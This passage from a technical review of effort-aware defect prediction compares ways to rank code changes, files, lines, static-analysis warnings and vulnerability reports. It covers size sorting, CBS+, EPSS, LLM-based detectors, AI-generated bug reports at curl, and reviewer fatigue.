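Fu and Menzies (2017) reran the experiment in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, using the code that Yang and colleagues had put online. They got the same recall for LT and AGE and came within 0.02 for EALR. They also added their own method, OneWay, which tries all 12 sorts on the training months, scores each one by several measures, and applies the sort with the best average score to the new changes. The table gives the median Recall@20% from their runs.

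| Project | EALR | LT | AGE | OneWay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugzilla | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Eclipse Platform | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Mozilla | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Columba | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PostgreSQL | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Fu and Menzies present their results as a refutation. Depending on the project, only two to six of the 12 sorts had significantly better recall than the best of four trained models, and about half did worse. A team without labels cannot tell in advance which sorts will do well, so Fu and Menzies argue that it still needs labelled data, even if only to choose a metric.

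This falls short of refuting Yang and colleagues, who had claimed only that many simple sorts beat trained models. LT beats EALR in every row of the table. OneWay uses labels and still does no better than LT on average. Its one clear success is Columba, where it picked a sort other than LT and gained 12 percentage points. Fu and Menzies write that the trained models were not outstandingly better and endorse the search for simple methods.

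Their results on precision favor the trained models more clearly. None of the 12 simple sorts was significantly more precise than the best trained model on any project. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an average precision of 46% within the budget, compared with 19% for OneWay.

### Why a line budget favours small changes

Huang, Xia and Lo (2017), in *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models*, explained where LT's recall came from, and Huang and colleagues extended the work a year later. Change sizes are extremely uneven. Most changes in the six projects are short, and some, such as those that only rename a file, alter no lines. The largest change in Columba has about 87,000 lines, 13% of the lines changed in that project's history. Reviewing it would use almost two-thirds of a 20% budget.

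Suppose a project has 900 changes of 10 lines, 5% of them defective, and 100 changes of 810 lines, 40% of them defective. The total is 90,000 lines, so a 20% budget is 18,000. Starting with the smallest changes, a reviewer inspects all 900 short ones and 11 long ones, and finds about 49 of the 85 defective changes, or 58%. Starting with the changes most likely to be defective, the reviewer inspects 22 long ones and finds about nine. Size sorting has much higher recall here even though it starts with the safest changes, but the reviewer has to open 91% of all changes.

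LT has the same advantage to a lesser degree, because changes to short files tend to be short too. In the time-ordered tests, reviewers following LT would have opened an average of 516 changes in a two-month period, compared with 223 for EALR. When Huang and colleagues tested on each whole project with models trained on the other five, the averages were 24,076 for LT and 7,677 for EALR.

They also tested OneWay and their own method, CBS+, which sorts probably defective changes by *p*/size and lists the rest after them. The table gives the time-ordered results, averaged over the six projects.

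| Method | Recall@20% | Precision | PCI@20% | IFA | Normalised Popt | Popt@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EALR | 0.310 | 0.201 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.572 | 0.265 |
| LT | 0.428 | 0.159 | 0.599 | 53 | 0.712 | 0.327 |
| OneWay | 0.422 | 0.186 | 0.523 | 65 | 0.699 | 0.312 |
| CBS+ | 0.466 | 0.281 | 0.331 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.426 |

LT's recall is less impressive given its PCI@20%, the share of changes that reviewers have to open. They would open 60% of the changes to find 43% of the defective ones, so a change near the top of LT's list is less likely to be defective than one picked at random. EALR also does slightly worse than random picking, since reviewers would open 33% of the changes to find 31% of the defective ones. CBS+ is the only method in the table that does better than random, finding 47% of the defective changes when reviewers open 33% of all changes. But its recall was significantly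 higher than LT's, with at least a moderate difference, in only two of the six projects.

Like LT, OneWay has a higher Popt than CBS+ when measured over the whole curve, but a lower one over the first 20% of the effort.

The difference in initial false alarms is much larger. With LT, a reviewer would have inspected an average of 53 clean changes before reaching the first defective one. In the tests across projects, the average was 1,844. The worst case was Eclipse Platform, where the first 5,004 changes on LT's list were all clean. About 14% of that project's changes are defective, so chance cannot explain a run that long. Changes to the shortest files must be a distinct group that is almost never labelled defective.

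These IFA figures come from the 2018 paper. The code for the 2017 paper counted false alarms up to the second defective change instead of the first, and Huang and colleagues corrected this error in the longer 2018 version. The corrected values are generally lower, but LT still does far worse than EALR.

### Sorting by the size of the change itself

The dispute had so far left out the most obvious sort, which orders changes by churn, the number of lines added plus lines deleted. As their paper went to press, Fu and Menzies learned that Liu and colleagues had tried this sort and had done far better than both EALR and OneWay. Fu and Menzies had no time to confirm the result, but suggested a fairer test in which every trained model could also use churn.

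Huang and colleagues' 2018 paper contains something close to that test. It compares sorting by size with ranking all changes by *p*/size, which is CBS+ with its cutoff set to zero. Both rankings use the size of the change, so any difference between them comes from *p*, the trained model's probability.

| Test | Ranking | Recall@20% | Precision | PCI@20% | IFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later periods | Size sorting | 0.659 | 0.171 | 0.855 | 68 |
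| Later periods | *p*/size | 0.650 | 0.181 | 0.807 | 1 |
| Random tenths | Size sorting | 0.725 | 0.179 | 0.891 | 320 |
| Random tenths | *p*/size | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Other projects | Size sorting | 0.749 | 0.181 | 0.903 | 3,203 |
| Other projects | *p*/size | 0.756 | 0.183 | 0.897 | 1 |

Both rankings find far more defective changes than CBS+ with its usual cutoff. Using the trained probability barely changes recall, but it removes nearly all the initial false alarms, because the model identifies risky changes among the many tiny ones and ranks a few of them first.

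The effect on recall is small because ranking by *p*/*c* depends mostly on size. Sizes in these projects range from a few lines to tens of thousands, while the probabilities from a typical classifier vary much less. Correcting the probabilities for the balanced training data might give them more influence, but this comparison did not include that step.

Results on files are similar. In Guo and colleagues' 2024 experiments, size sorting had slightly higher recall than *p*/lines, and EALTR beat size sorting on only 14 of 30 data sets. Trained models have not consistently beaten size sorting on recall within a budget of lines.

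### Files in unfamiliar projects

A team with no labelled history can also borrow a model trained on other projects. Zhou and colleagues (2018) reported that sorting files by size did as well as or better than most such models. They took the models' scores from the original papers, which used different set-ups and measures. Ni, Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, using one set of tools on 82 projects. They chose four trained methods that had ranked at the top of an earlier comparison of 24.

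When effort is unlimited, it makes sense to sort files from largest to smallest, because large files are more likely to contain a defect. This order averaged an ROC area of 0.73 or 0.74 on each of the four collections of data, and no trained method averaged more than 0.70 on any of them. Published models were therefore often worse than a line count at recognising defective files.

When effort was limited, the trained methods and smallest-first sorting each did better on some measures. But the comparison put the trained methods at a disadvantage because Ni and colleagues used only *p* to rank the files for those methods, which uses up the budget on a few long files.

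Their own method, EASC, applies the CBS+ approach to files. It beat smallest-first sorting on most effort-aware measures, usually by a large margin. These measures included the share of files opened and the share of defective files found within 1,000 and 2,000 lines, which a reviewer could realistically finish. This result supports combining a model with a line count, but some of EASC's lead over the older methods must come from dividing by size rather than from better predictions.

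### The comparison at Alibaba

Until then, all the evidence on code changes had come from the six open-source projects. Yan, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect identification in practice*, tested the same methods on 196,790 changes from 14 projects at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, leaving out the most recent group because many of its defects might not have been found yet.

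| Method | Recall@20% | Precision | PCI@20% | IFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EALR | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 8 |
| LT | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 47 |
| OneWay | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 155 |
| CBS+ | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 5 |
| Size sorting | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 164 |

The result that started the dispute did not carry over, as LT had lower recall than EALR in all 14 projects. A company that adopted LT because of the open-source results would have found barely more than the 20% that a random order finds. This supports Fu and Menzies' warning that a metric can work on some projects and fail on others.

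Size sorting, in contrast, performed almost the same as it had on open-source changes, finding 66% of the defective changes by opening 86% of all changes. It found more defective changes than CBS+ in every project. CBS+ found 48% of them by opening 29% of all changes, and its precision was more than twice that of size sorting. Yan and colleagues judged CBS+ the best method overall and built a tool on it.

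They also report a ROC area of 0.78 for size sorting and 0.80 for CBS+, a difference that was not statistically significant. If larger changes are more often defective, a smallest-first list should score below 0.5 on this measure, so the 0.78 presumably refers to sorting largest first. If so, the size of a change predicts its risk nearly as well as the trained model does.

CBS+ may have learned mostly about size in another form. To see which inputs mattered, Yan and colleagues shuffled the values of one metric at a time and measured how much worse CBS+ became. The number of files a change touches mattered most in 13 of the 14 Alibaba projects and in all ten open-source projects they examined for comparison. A change that touches many files is usually long. Whether the change repairs a defect, which a line count cannot show, also mattered in most of the Alibaba projects.

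### Early false alarms and the number of changes opened

Researchers disagree about what to do with a ranking that has high recall but begins with a long run of clean items. Some treat a low IFA as a requirement, because reviewers who find nothing in the first ten items may stop using the tool, making its recall over the rest of the list irrelevant. By that standard, size sorting, LT and OneWay are unusable, whatever their other results.

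The other view is that IFA is one of several drawbacks that a team can weigh against recall. Huang and colleagues lean towards the requirement but acknowledge that circumstances matter. If a large group shares the list, each person sees few of the false alarms, and recall may matter more than precision. If 20 reviewers split LT's 53 initial false alarms evenly, each sees fewer than three. IFA also counts items regardless of their length, and the first 50 items on a smallest-first list may take only a few minutes to read.

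The choice between the two views matters less than it seems for code changes, because *p*/size matched the recall of size sorting with an average IFA of no more than 1. It can matter a lot for files. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a team that switched from *p*/lines to CBS+ would have halved its initial false alarms but missed a third of the defective files it could have found.

For changes, the harder trade-off is between recall and the number of changes opened. Huang and colleagues reject sorting by *p*/size and sorting by size as impractical because reviewers would have to open at least 80% of all changes.

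They also asked developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies to compare 30 changes with ten changes, each set totaling 300 lines. Of the 54 who replied, 37 (69%) expected the 30 changes to take substantially longer, and many of those who gave reasons mentioned switching between tasks or checking more surrounding code. Eleven expected the ten changes to take longer because long changes are harder to understand, and six saw no real difference. These are opinions, not measured times, but they suggest that a budget measured in lines understates the work that sorting by size creates.

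The average change in the six projects has about 90 lines. If opening a change takes as much effort as reading ten more lines, then, by a rough calculation, size sorting uses about 27% of the total effort instead of 20%, and CBS+ uses about 21%. If opening a change takes as much effort as reading 50 lines, the figures are 43% and 25%. Size sorting's advantage in recall therefore depends on how much effort it takes to open a change, which none of these studies measured.

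### Old projects and uncertain labels

Yang and colleagues, Fu and Menzies, and Huang and colleagues all used the same six projects, whose changes date from 1996 to 2010. Their agreement on the basic numbers confirms that the code works, but it is not independent evidence about other software. The Alibaba data come from a company and date from 2012 to 2018. Sorting by size had high recall and poor precision in both sets of data, so these are probably general results of uneven change sizes, but the ranking of LT against EALR evidently does not generalize.

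The labels in both sets come from SZZ, whose errors may depend on the size of a change. A long change leaves thousands of lines that a later repair might alter, but a change that only renames a file or deletes lines leaves none, so SZZ can hardly ever identify it as the source of a defect. Some of the tiny changes at the top of a smallest-first list may therefore be labeled clean only because of how SZZ works, which would exaggerate the list's initial false alarms. The same bias would improve the measured results of any model that associates size with risk.

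Almost all these comparisons replay old data. Yan and colleagues studied their tool in use at Alibaba, but they built it on CBS+ alone. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same hours and the same queue, sorted by size for one group and by *p*/size for the other, and count the defects each group confirmed. Until someone runs such a test, a team has good reason to use size sorting as the baseline that any trained model must beat, and to count the changes opened as well as the lines read.

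## Ranking lines of code, tool warnings and vulnerability reports

Sorting by size works well for files and code changes because their lengths vary so much. Lines of code all count as the same length, however, and the length of a tool warning or vulnerability report is a poor guide to the work of checking it. Ranking these items therefore depends on *p* and on how many minutes each one takes to check.

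### Lines within a file

A developer who knows that a file is probably defective still has to find the defect within it. *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023) cites two studies suggesting that practitioners would benefit from defect predictions for individual lines.

In *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues estimated how much reading such predictions could save. They studied 32 releases of nine open-source Java systems and counted a line as defective if a bug fix after the release removed it. In a typical defective file, only 1.2% to 2.5% of the lines were defective, depending on the system. The methods (routines) that contained those lines made up 14% to 32% of the file. In one system, Camel, 46% of defective files had a single defective line.

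These percentages are the most that inspecting smaller items could save. In an example from the same paper, a 100-line file contains a 30-line method with five defective lines. Reading only those five lines would take 5% of the effort of reading the file. But if a reviewer must read the whole method to judge any line in it, the effort falls only to 30%, even if a tool marks exactly the defective lines.

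Training a model on lines directly is difficult. Most of the metrics that defect prediction uses describe files or changes, and even the smallest data set in the study had 259,617 lines. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues' method, LineDP, therefore learns from files and works back to lines:

1. Train a classifier to recognise defective files from how often each code token (a name, keyword or symbol) appears in them.
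2. For a file that the classifier considers defective, use LIME, a general technique for explaining predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of the file, observes how the prediction changes, and estimates how much each token contributed.
3. Flag the lines that contain the tokens with the largest contributions.

LineDP flagged 61% of defective lines and 47% of clean ones. If 2% of lines are defective, only about 2.6% of the flagged lines are, so the flags are hardly better than chance. When used to rank lines, LineDP placed 27% of the defective ones in the top 20% of the ranking, compared with about 20% for a random order. It beat all six alternatives in the study, including two static-analysis tools. On average, a reviewer would read 16 clean lines before the first defective one, which is much less work than reading 16 clean files.

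*JITLine* (2021) applies the same idea to code changes. It predicts whether a change is defective, uses LIME to score the tokens in it, and adds up the scores in each line. On 37,524 changes from OpenStack and Qt, its top ten lines were 133% to 150% more accurate than those of a baseline that looks for unusual code. It also reports a 17% to 51% gain in "PCI@20%LOC". This metric is the share of defective changes found within 20% of the lines (Recall@20%), not the share of changes that a reviewer has to open, despite its name.

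DeepLineDP, a neural network from 2022, processes the tokens in each line and then the lines in each file. It learns an attention weight for each token, which controls how much that token influences the prediction for the file. It ranks lines by the weights of their tokens, so it needs no separate explanation step.

The scores from all three methods measure a token's influence on a prediction about a whole file or change, not the probability that a line is defective. They can order the lines within one file, but a line with twice the score of a line in another file is not necessarily twice as likely to be defective. A team with several suspicious files still needs to decide how much time to spend on each.

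### Warnings that developers act on

Static-analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about patterns that often cause trouble, such as using a pointer that may be empty. Many warnings are false or too trivial to fix, so researchers train models to estimate the probability that a warning is actionable, meaning that a developer would change the code in response. The ranking score uses this probability as *p*.

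Researchers usually label warnings by comparing two versions of a project. They label a warning actionable if it has disappeared from the later version but its file still exists, and a false alarm if the later version still has it. In 2018, Wang, Wang and Wang reduced 116 features of warnings and code to 23 "golden features", and later studies reported almost perfect predictions with them.

*Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) found that much of this success came from data leakage, in which a model receives information during testing that it would not have in use. Some of the golden features measured the share of actionable warnings in the surrounding code, and researchers had calculated that share from the labels the model was supposed to predict. If a file contains only one warning, for example, that share is the warning's label. Many test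 warnings also appeared in the training data.

Choosing a different later version changed which warnings were labelled actionable, and the labels often differed from people's judgement. Developers can remove a warning without ever reading it, by deleting an old feature, and can leave a real defect in place because they haven't had time to fix it.

*JITLine* points to a subtler case of leakage in CC2Vec, a neural network for code changes that used the test changes during training, though without their labels. A team cannot do that in practice, because future changes do not exist when it trains the model. To avoid both kinds of leakage, researchers have to calculate every feature from what the team knew when the warning or change appeared.

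### Known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Once one appears in the CVE catalogue, organisations that use the software have to decide how soon to install the fix. Many sort vulnerabilities by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. CVSS does not estimate how likely an attack is.

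The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does. FIRST, an association of security incident-response teams, publishes daily EPSS scores, which estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit each vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST judges a patching policy by three quantities:

- Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the policy selects for patching.
- Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that it selects, which is recall.
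- Efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which is precision.

FIRST compared two policies on 139,473 vulnerabilities, of which attackers tried to exploit 3,852 in October 2023.

| Policy | Selected | Exploited among them | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 3% | 63% | 65% |

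The severity policy has higher coverage, but it requires more than 20 times as many patches. If a team could install only 3,735 patches and picked them at random from the vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of at least 7, it would expect to patch 148 exploited ones. That is a coverage of about 4%, compared with 63% for the same number of patches chosen using EPSS. Starting with the highest severity scores might do somewhat better than picking at random. These figures are for version 3 of EPSS, which FIRST replaced in March 2025, so the current version would give different numbers.

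"Exploited" here means that a sensor recorded an attempt, so when EPSS correctly predicts an attack that no sensor recorded, the prediction is counted as wrong. The comparison also treats every patch as equal work, although one may take minutes and another may require a hospital to shut down a system overnight. In the ranking rule, *p* comes from EPSS, *c* is the time to install the patch, and *w* is the harm a successful attack would do. CVSS can inform *w* only roughly, because a score of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a score of 5.

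Researchers have also used language models for this sorting. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that the models' advantage over older methods varied from one period to another. None of the studies tested whether the models' explanations helped human analysts. One found that a model's judgement of a report's severity shifts with the other reports in the same batch. This is a problem for ranking because a report's position then depends partly on what else is in the prompt.

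### Changes that introduce vulnerabilities

A team can also try to catch vulnerabilities when a developer submits the change that creates them. This is a form of just-in-time defect prediction, but vulnerabilities are much rarer than defects in general. In one set of labels for the Linux kernel, only 245 of about 77,000 training changes (0.3%) had introduced a vulnerability.

Researchers create such labels by working back from fixes, as they do for ordinary defects. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how the labels affect the results by combining four ways of identifying fixes with four ways of tracing them back, using data from Linux and the encryption library OpenSSL. In OpenSSL, official vulnerability records yielded 114 fixes, while a search for security-related words in developers' comments yielded 1,086.

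They trained 840 models and ranked later changes by *p*. They then measured the share of vulnerable changes found when reviewers could inspect 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the changes. The table gives the average over all five budgets for each way of identifying fixes.

| How researchers identified fixes | Vulnerable changes found |
|---|---|
| Official records | 38.2% |
| Records plus strict automatic matching | 37.8% |
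| Records plus a language model | 36.7% |
| Records plus a keyword search | 34.2% |

The keyword search supplied far more examples but made the ranking worse, so the accuracy of the labels mattered more than their number. The best full combination took fixes from official records and used V-SZZ, a variant of SZZ made for vulnerabilities, to trace them back to the changes that introduced the vulnerabilities. Averaged over the five budgets, it found 39% of vulnerable changes. A random order would have found about 11.5%, because that is the average budget.

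The same models were very poor classifiers. With a cutoff of 0.5, the best combinations of labels scored about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A team that looked only at this result would discard the models, even though their rankings find more than three times as many vulnerable changes as chance.

However, the budgets count changes rather than lines or minutes. One of the six models, LApredict, uses only the number of lines added, so it ranks the longest changes highest. If the other models also tend to rank longer changes higher, inspecting the top 5% of changes could mean reading much more than 5% of the changed lines. Tran and colleagues did not rank by *p*/*c*, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the budget were counted in lines.

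They also tested how well three of the models could locate vulnerable lines, using 40 changes with 33,480 lines in total, 161 of which they had marked as vulnerable. They scored each change as 1 divided by the rank of the first vulnerable line. The best average was 0.40. A model could get that average by always ranking a vulnerable line second or third, or by ranking one first in 40% of changes and far down the list in the rest. Labels from a language model that traced fixes back to their origins worked better than labels from SZZ for this task, but slightly worse for ranking changes.

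### Findings written by language models

Language models can also read the code and describe a vulnerability, with a location and a reason. A false finding can be as detailed and convincing as a true one.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. The detectors were two general coding agents (Codex and Claude Code), five specialised tools built on language models, and four traditional static-analysis tools. The table gives averages for seven of them, including three of the specialised tools, which used the language model GPT-5.4. The false discovery rate is the share of warnings that are wrong, or 1 minus precision.

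| Detector | Type | Warnings per C/C++ project | False | Warnings per Java project | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Agent | 2.4 | 9% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Claude Code | Agent | 6.0 | 74% | 5.1 | 82% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 50 | 95% | – | – |
| IRIS | Specialised | – | – | 22 | 79% |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | – | 356 | 96% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 753 | 86% | 6.7 | 77% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 4.4 | 100% | 27 | 93% |

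The two agents and CodeQL cover all the vulnerability types in the study, but the other detectors cover only some, so the averages are not all based on the same projects. Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, including its own. Li and colleagues checked 621 of these labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project. Codex never issued more than six warnings for a project, so the check should have covered nearly all of its own.

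A detector with a low false discovery rate can still miss vulnerabilities. On a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, Codex found 165 with 355 warnings, and Claude Code found 192 with 626. Claude Code found 27 more vulnerabilities but produced 271 more warnings, or about ten extra warnings for each extra vulnerability. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a warning takes to check.

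Two researchers in the study spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings to find out why false ones arise, or about 25 minutes per warning. Only deciding whether a warning is true would probably take less time, but developers would also have other work to do on the true ones. Of the 6,442 warnings in the whole sample, 5,896 were false. At 25 minutes per warning, a person reading them in random order would spend about five hours per real vulnerability.

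Li and colleagues traced the false warnings to a few main causes:

- In 63% of cases, the tool misjudged a harmless piece of code as relevant to security. One language model took an ordinary variable named "new" for newly allocated memory that might be missing.
- In 15%, the tool did not follow the code across functions or files. Claude Code reported that a function in Linux failed to release memory, but the code that called the function released it.
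- In 9%, the tool overlooked a check or a clean-up step that made the code safe.

These shares mostly reflect the tools that produce the most warnings. IRIS with its original model, GPT-4, produced almost a third of the false warnings. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 cut IRIS's output from 232 warnings per project to 22 and its false discovery rate from 98% to 79%.

False warnings also come in groups. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings for the multimedia project gpac, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. The project's rules guarantee that certain functions never return a null pointer, so its developers leave out a check that CodeQL expects. A reviewer who learns this from one warning can dismiss thousands, so a team should treat such a group as a single item.

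### Findings read per vulnerability

A reviewer with limited time also needs to know which findings to read first. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) tests a tool called Creed on 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities. Creed asks a language model to list what a function does and what its developer must have assumed. The model then judges whether each assumption is reasonable and under what conditions it would fail.

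One function that checked logins returned the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that attackers could not learn which accounts existed. Creed reported that the function did extra work when the account existed, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the response. None of the four other tools in the comparison found this flaw.

Liu and Böhme count the findings a person must read for each known vulnerability found, and call this overhead. They assume that the person reads the findings on each function in the order the tool wrote them. None of the tools, including Creed, ranks its findings. The table shows Creed's results. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published recall and overhead.

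| Findings read per function | Recall | Vulnerabilities found | Findings read in total | Extra findings per extra vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 23 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 34 | 99 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 36 | 148 | 25 |
| All | 0.78 | 39 | 310 | 54 |

Creed's overall overhead of 7.9 findings per vulnerability does not show this steep rise. Someone who stops after two findings per function finds 34 of the 39 vulnerabilities while doing a third of the reading. The best tool depends on how many findings per function someone can read. With one, asking the same language model to think before answering gave a recall of 0.54, compared with Creed's 0.46. With three, Creed's recall was 0.72, higher than any other tool reached with all its findings.

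Reading the same number of findings from every function is an inefficient use of time. A tool that estimated the probability that each finding was correct could rank them all in one list, where the third finding on one function might come before the first on another. Filtering can also help, but it can lower recall. When Liu and Böhme passed Creed's findings to a set of language-model agents that debated and discarded some, overhead fell from 7.9 to 2.8 and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.36.

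Overhead exaggerates the waste in one respect, because it counts as false every finding that does not match the known vulnerability. Liu and Böhme checked Creed's first finding on each function by hand. Of these 50 findings, 23 described the known vulnerability and 14 described a different real one. The other 13 were false, ten of them because code outside the function prevented the problem.

But the test was much easier than real use, because every function counted in the overhead was vulnerable. In a real project most functions are not vulnerable, and a reader would have to go through findings on those as well. Even in the test, Creed reported the known vulnerability in six functions after developers had fixed it.

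### Reports from outside a project

Unlike a team that can limit its detector's output, an open-source project that accepts security reports from the public cannot control how many it receives. Language models now let anyone produce a plausible report in minutes.

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of the year's security reports were worthless machine-written text. The project was receiving about two reports a week, and about 5% of the vulnerabilities reported that year had proved real. In January 2026 he reported that the share of confirmed reports had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

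The seven-person security team handled two reports a week. Each report occupied three or four members, typically for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. At half an hour each, a report takes 1.5 to 2 person-hours, so the team spends about 10 to 13 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 30 to 40 when 5% are.

Most of that time goes to refuting false reports. With *a* minutes to confirm a report and *b* to refute one, as before, the expected effort per real vulnerability is

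*a* + *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of false reports for each real one. It rises from 5.7 to 19 as *p* falls from 15% to 5%, so the time spent on false reports per real one more than triples. A polished false report also increases *b*, because the team cannot dismiss it at a glance and has to trace the code to prove that the attack would fail.

In 2025, curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and Stenberg said the project would ban people who submitted worthless machine-written reports. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities. These measures aim to reduce the number of bad reports but don't rank the ones that arrive. Ending rewards may also discourage some good reporters.

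Rejecting every report that a machine helped to write would also discard real defects. In autumn 2025, Stenberg credited a researcher, Joshua Rogers, with a list of problems from AI-based code analysers that led to about 50 fixes in curl. Rogers had reviewed the tools' output before sending it, so he had already done some of the work of refuting false findings.

A project can also ask reporters for a short program that demonstrates the attack, which makes a false report quicker to refute. Suppose a report without such a program has a 20% chance of being real and takes 30 minutes to confirm or two hours to refute. Its expected effort is 102 minutes, and its score is about 0.12 real vulnerabilities per hour. Suppose another report includes a program and has only a 10% chance of being real, but running the program shows in ten minutes whether it is. Its score is 0.6 per hour, so the team should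 read it first.

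## How fatigue and false alarms change what reviewers find

The measures so far count a defect as found once a reviewer has inspected the item that contains it, but reviewers miss many defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short files with two planted defects. About half of the participants found each defect, and 30 found neither.

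Let *d* be the probability that a reviewer who inspects a defective item notices the defect. Inspecting an item then finds *p* × *d* defects on average, so the ranking score becomes

*p* × *d*/*c*.

The proof by swapping neighbours still works, with *p* × *d* in place of *p*. If *d* is the same for every item, the order stays the same and the team finds fewer defects. The order can change if some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose any defect in change E of the six-change queue would be a timing fault, and reviewers notice only 20% of timing faults but 80% of defects in the other changes. E's score falls from 0.75 to 0.15 per 100 lines, which moves it from first place to fourth. The lower rank means only that reading E is a poor use of time, so the team may still want to check it with automated tests.

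Reviewers may miss more defects because they get tired, because defects are so rare that they stop expecting any, because false alarms have made them distrust the tool, or because they rely too heavily on its output.

### Attention that declines during a session

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This decline may not carry over fully to code review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Code also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can reread it.

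Fregnan and colleagues tested something closer to code review. Each participant saw two planted defects, one in the first file and one in the last, and which defect came first varied between participants. One defect was an unchecked boundary case that denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement that made the program calculate the wrong shipping cost for the UK.

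| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the boundary case were 64% lower when its file came last. The smaller difference for the missing "break" could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, although the files were similar in length. The change had fewer than 320 lines, so attention can apparently decline well before a reviewer has worked for hours. About three-quarters of participants did not think position had affected whether they found the defects.

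Fregnan and colleagues also analysed pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the decline at about 16% per file. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a file without them may simply be correct.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined whether a file's position in a review affects defects, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Developers later changed 56.7% of files in first position as part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and tired reviewers may not be the cause. The pull requests averaged 2.3 files, so those with 30 were highly unusual. GitHub also lists files alphabetically, so a file's position partly reflects what kind of file it is.

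The best-known advice on session length comes from a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which Jason Cohen published in 2006. He recommended reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Cohen had a commercial interest in the subject because he founded SmartBear, which sells code review software. The study was also observational, and it measured how many defects reviewers logged per 1,000 lines but not how many the code contained. Reviewers may have logged fewer defects per line in large changes because they got tired, or because those changes had fewer defects per line to begin with.

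### A queue in which detection falls

Suppose a reviewer reads all six queued changes in *p*/*c* order, and *d* falls steadily from 0.9 at the first line to 0.4 at the thousandth. The table uses the average *d* over each change.

| Change | Lines | *p* | Average *d* | Expected defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| F | 10 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| C | 150 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
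| A | 400 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| B | 300 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| D | 100 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The reviewer finds 1.66 of the 2.32 expected defects. They would find 1.50 if the items were ranked by *p*, and 1.36 if the *p*/*c* order were reversed. If *d* stayed constant, they would find the same number in all three orders, because they read everything. Fatigue therefore makes the order matter even when a team has time to inspect every item.

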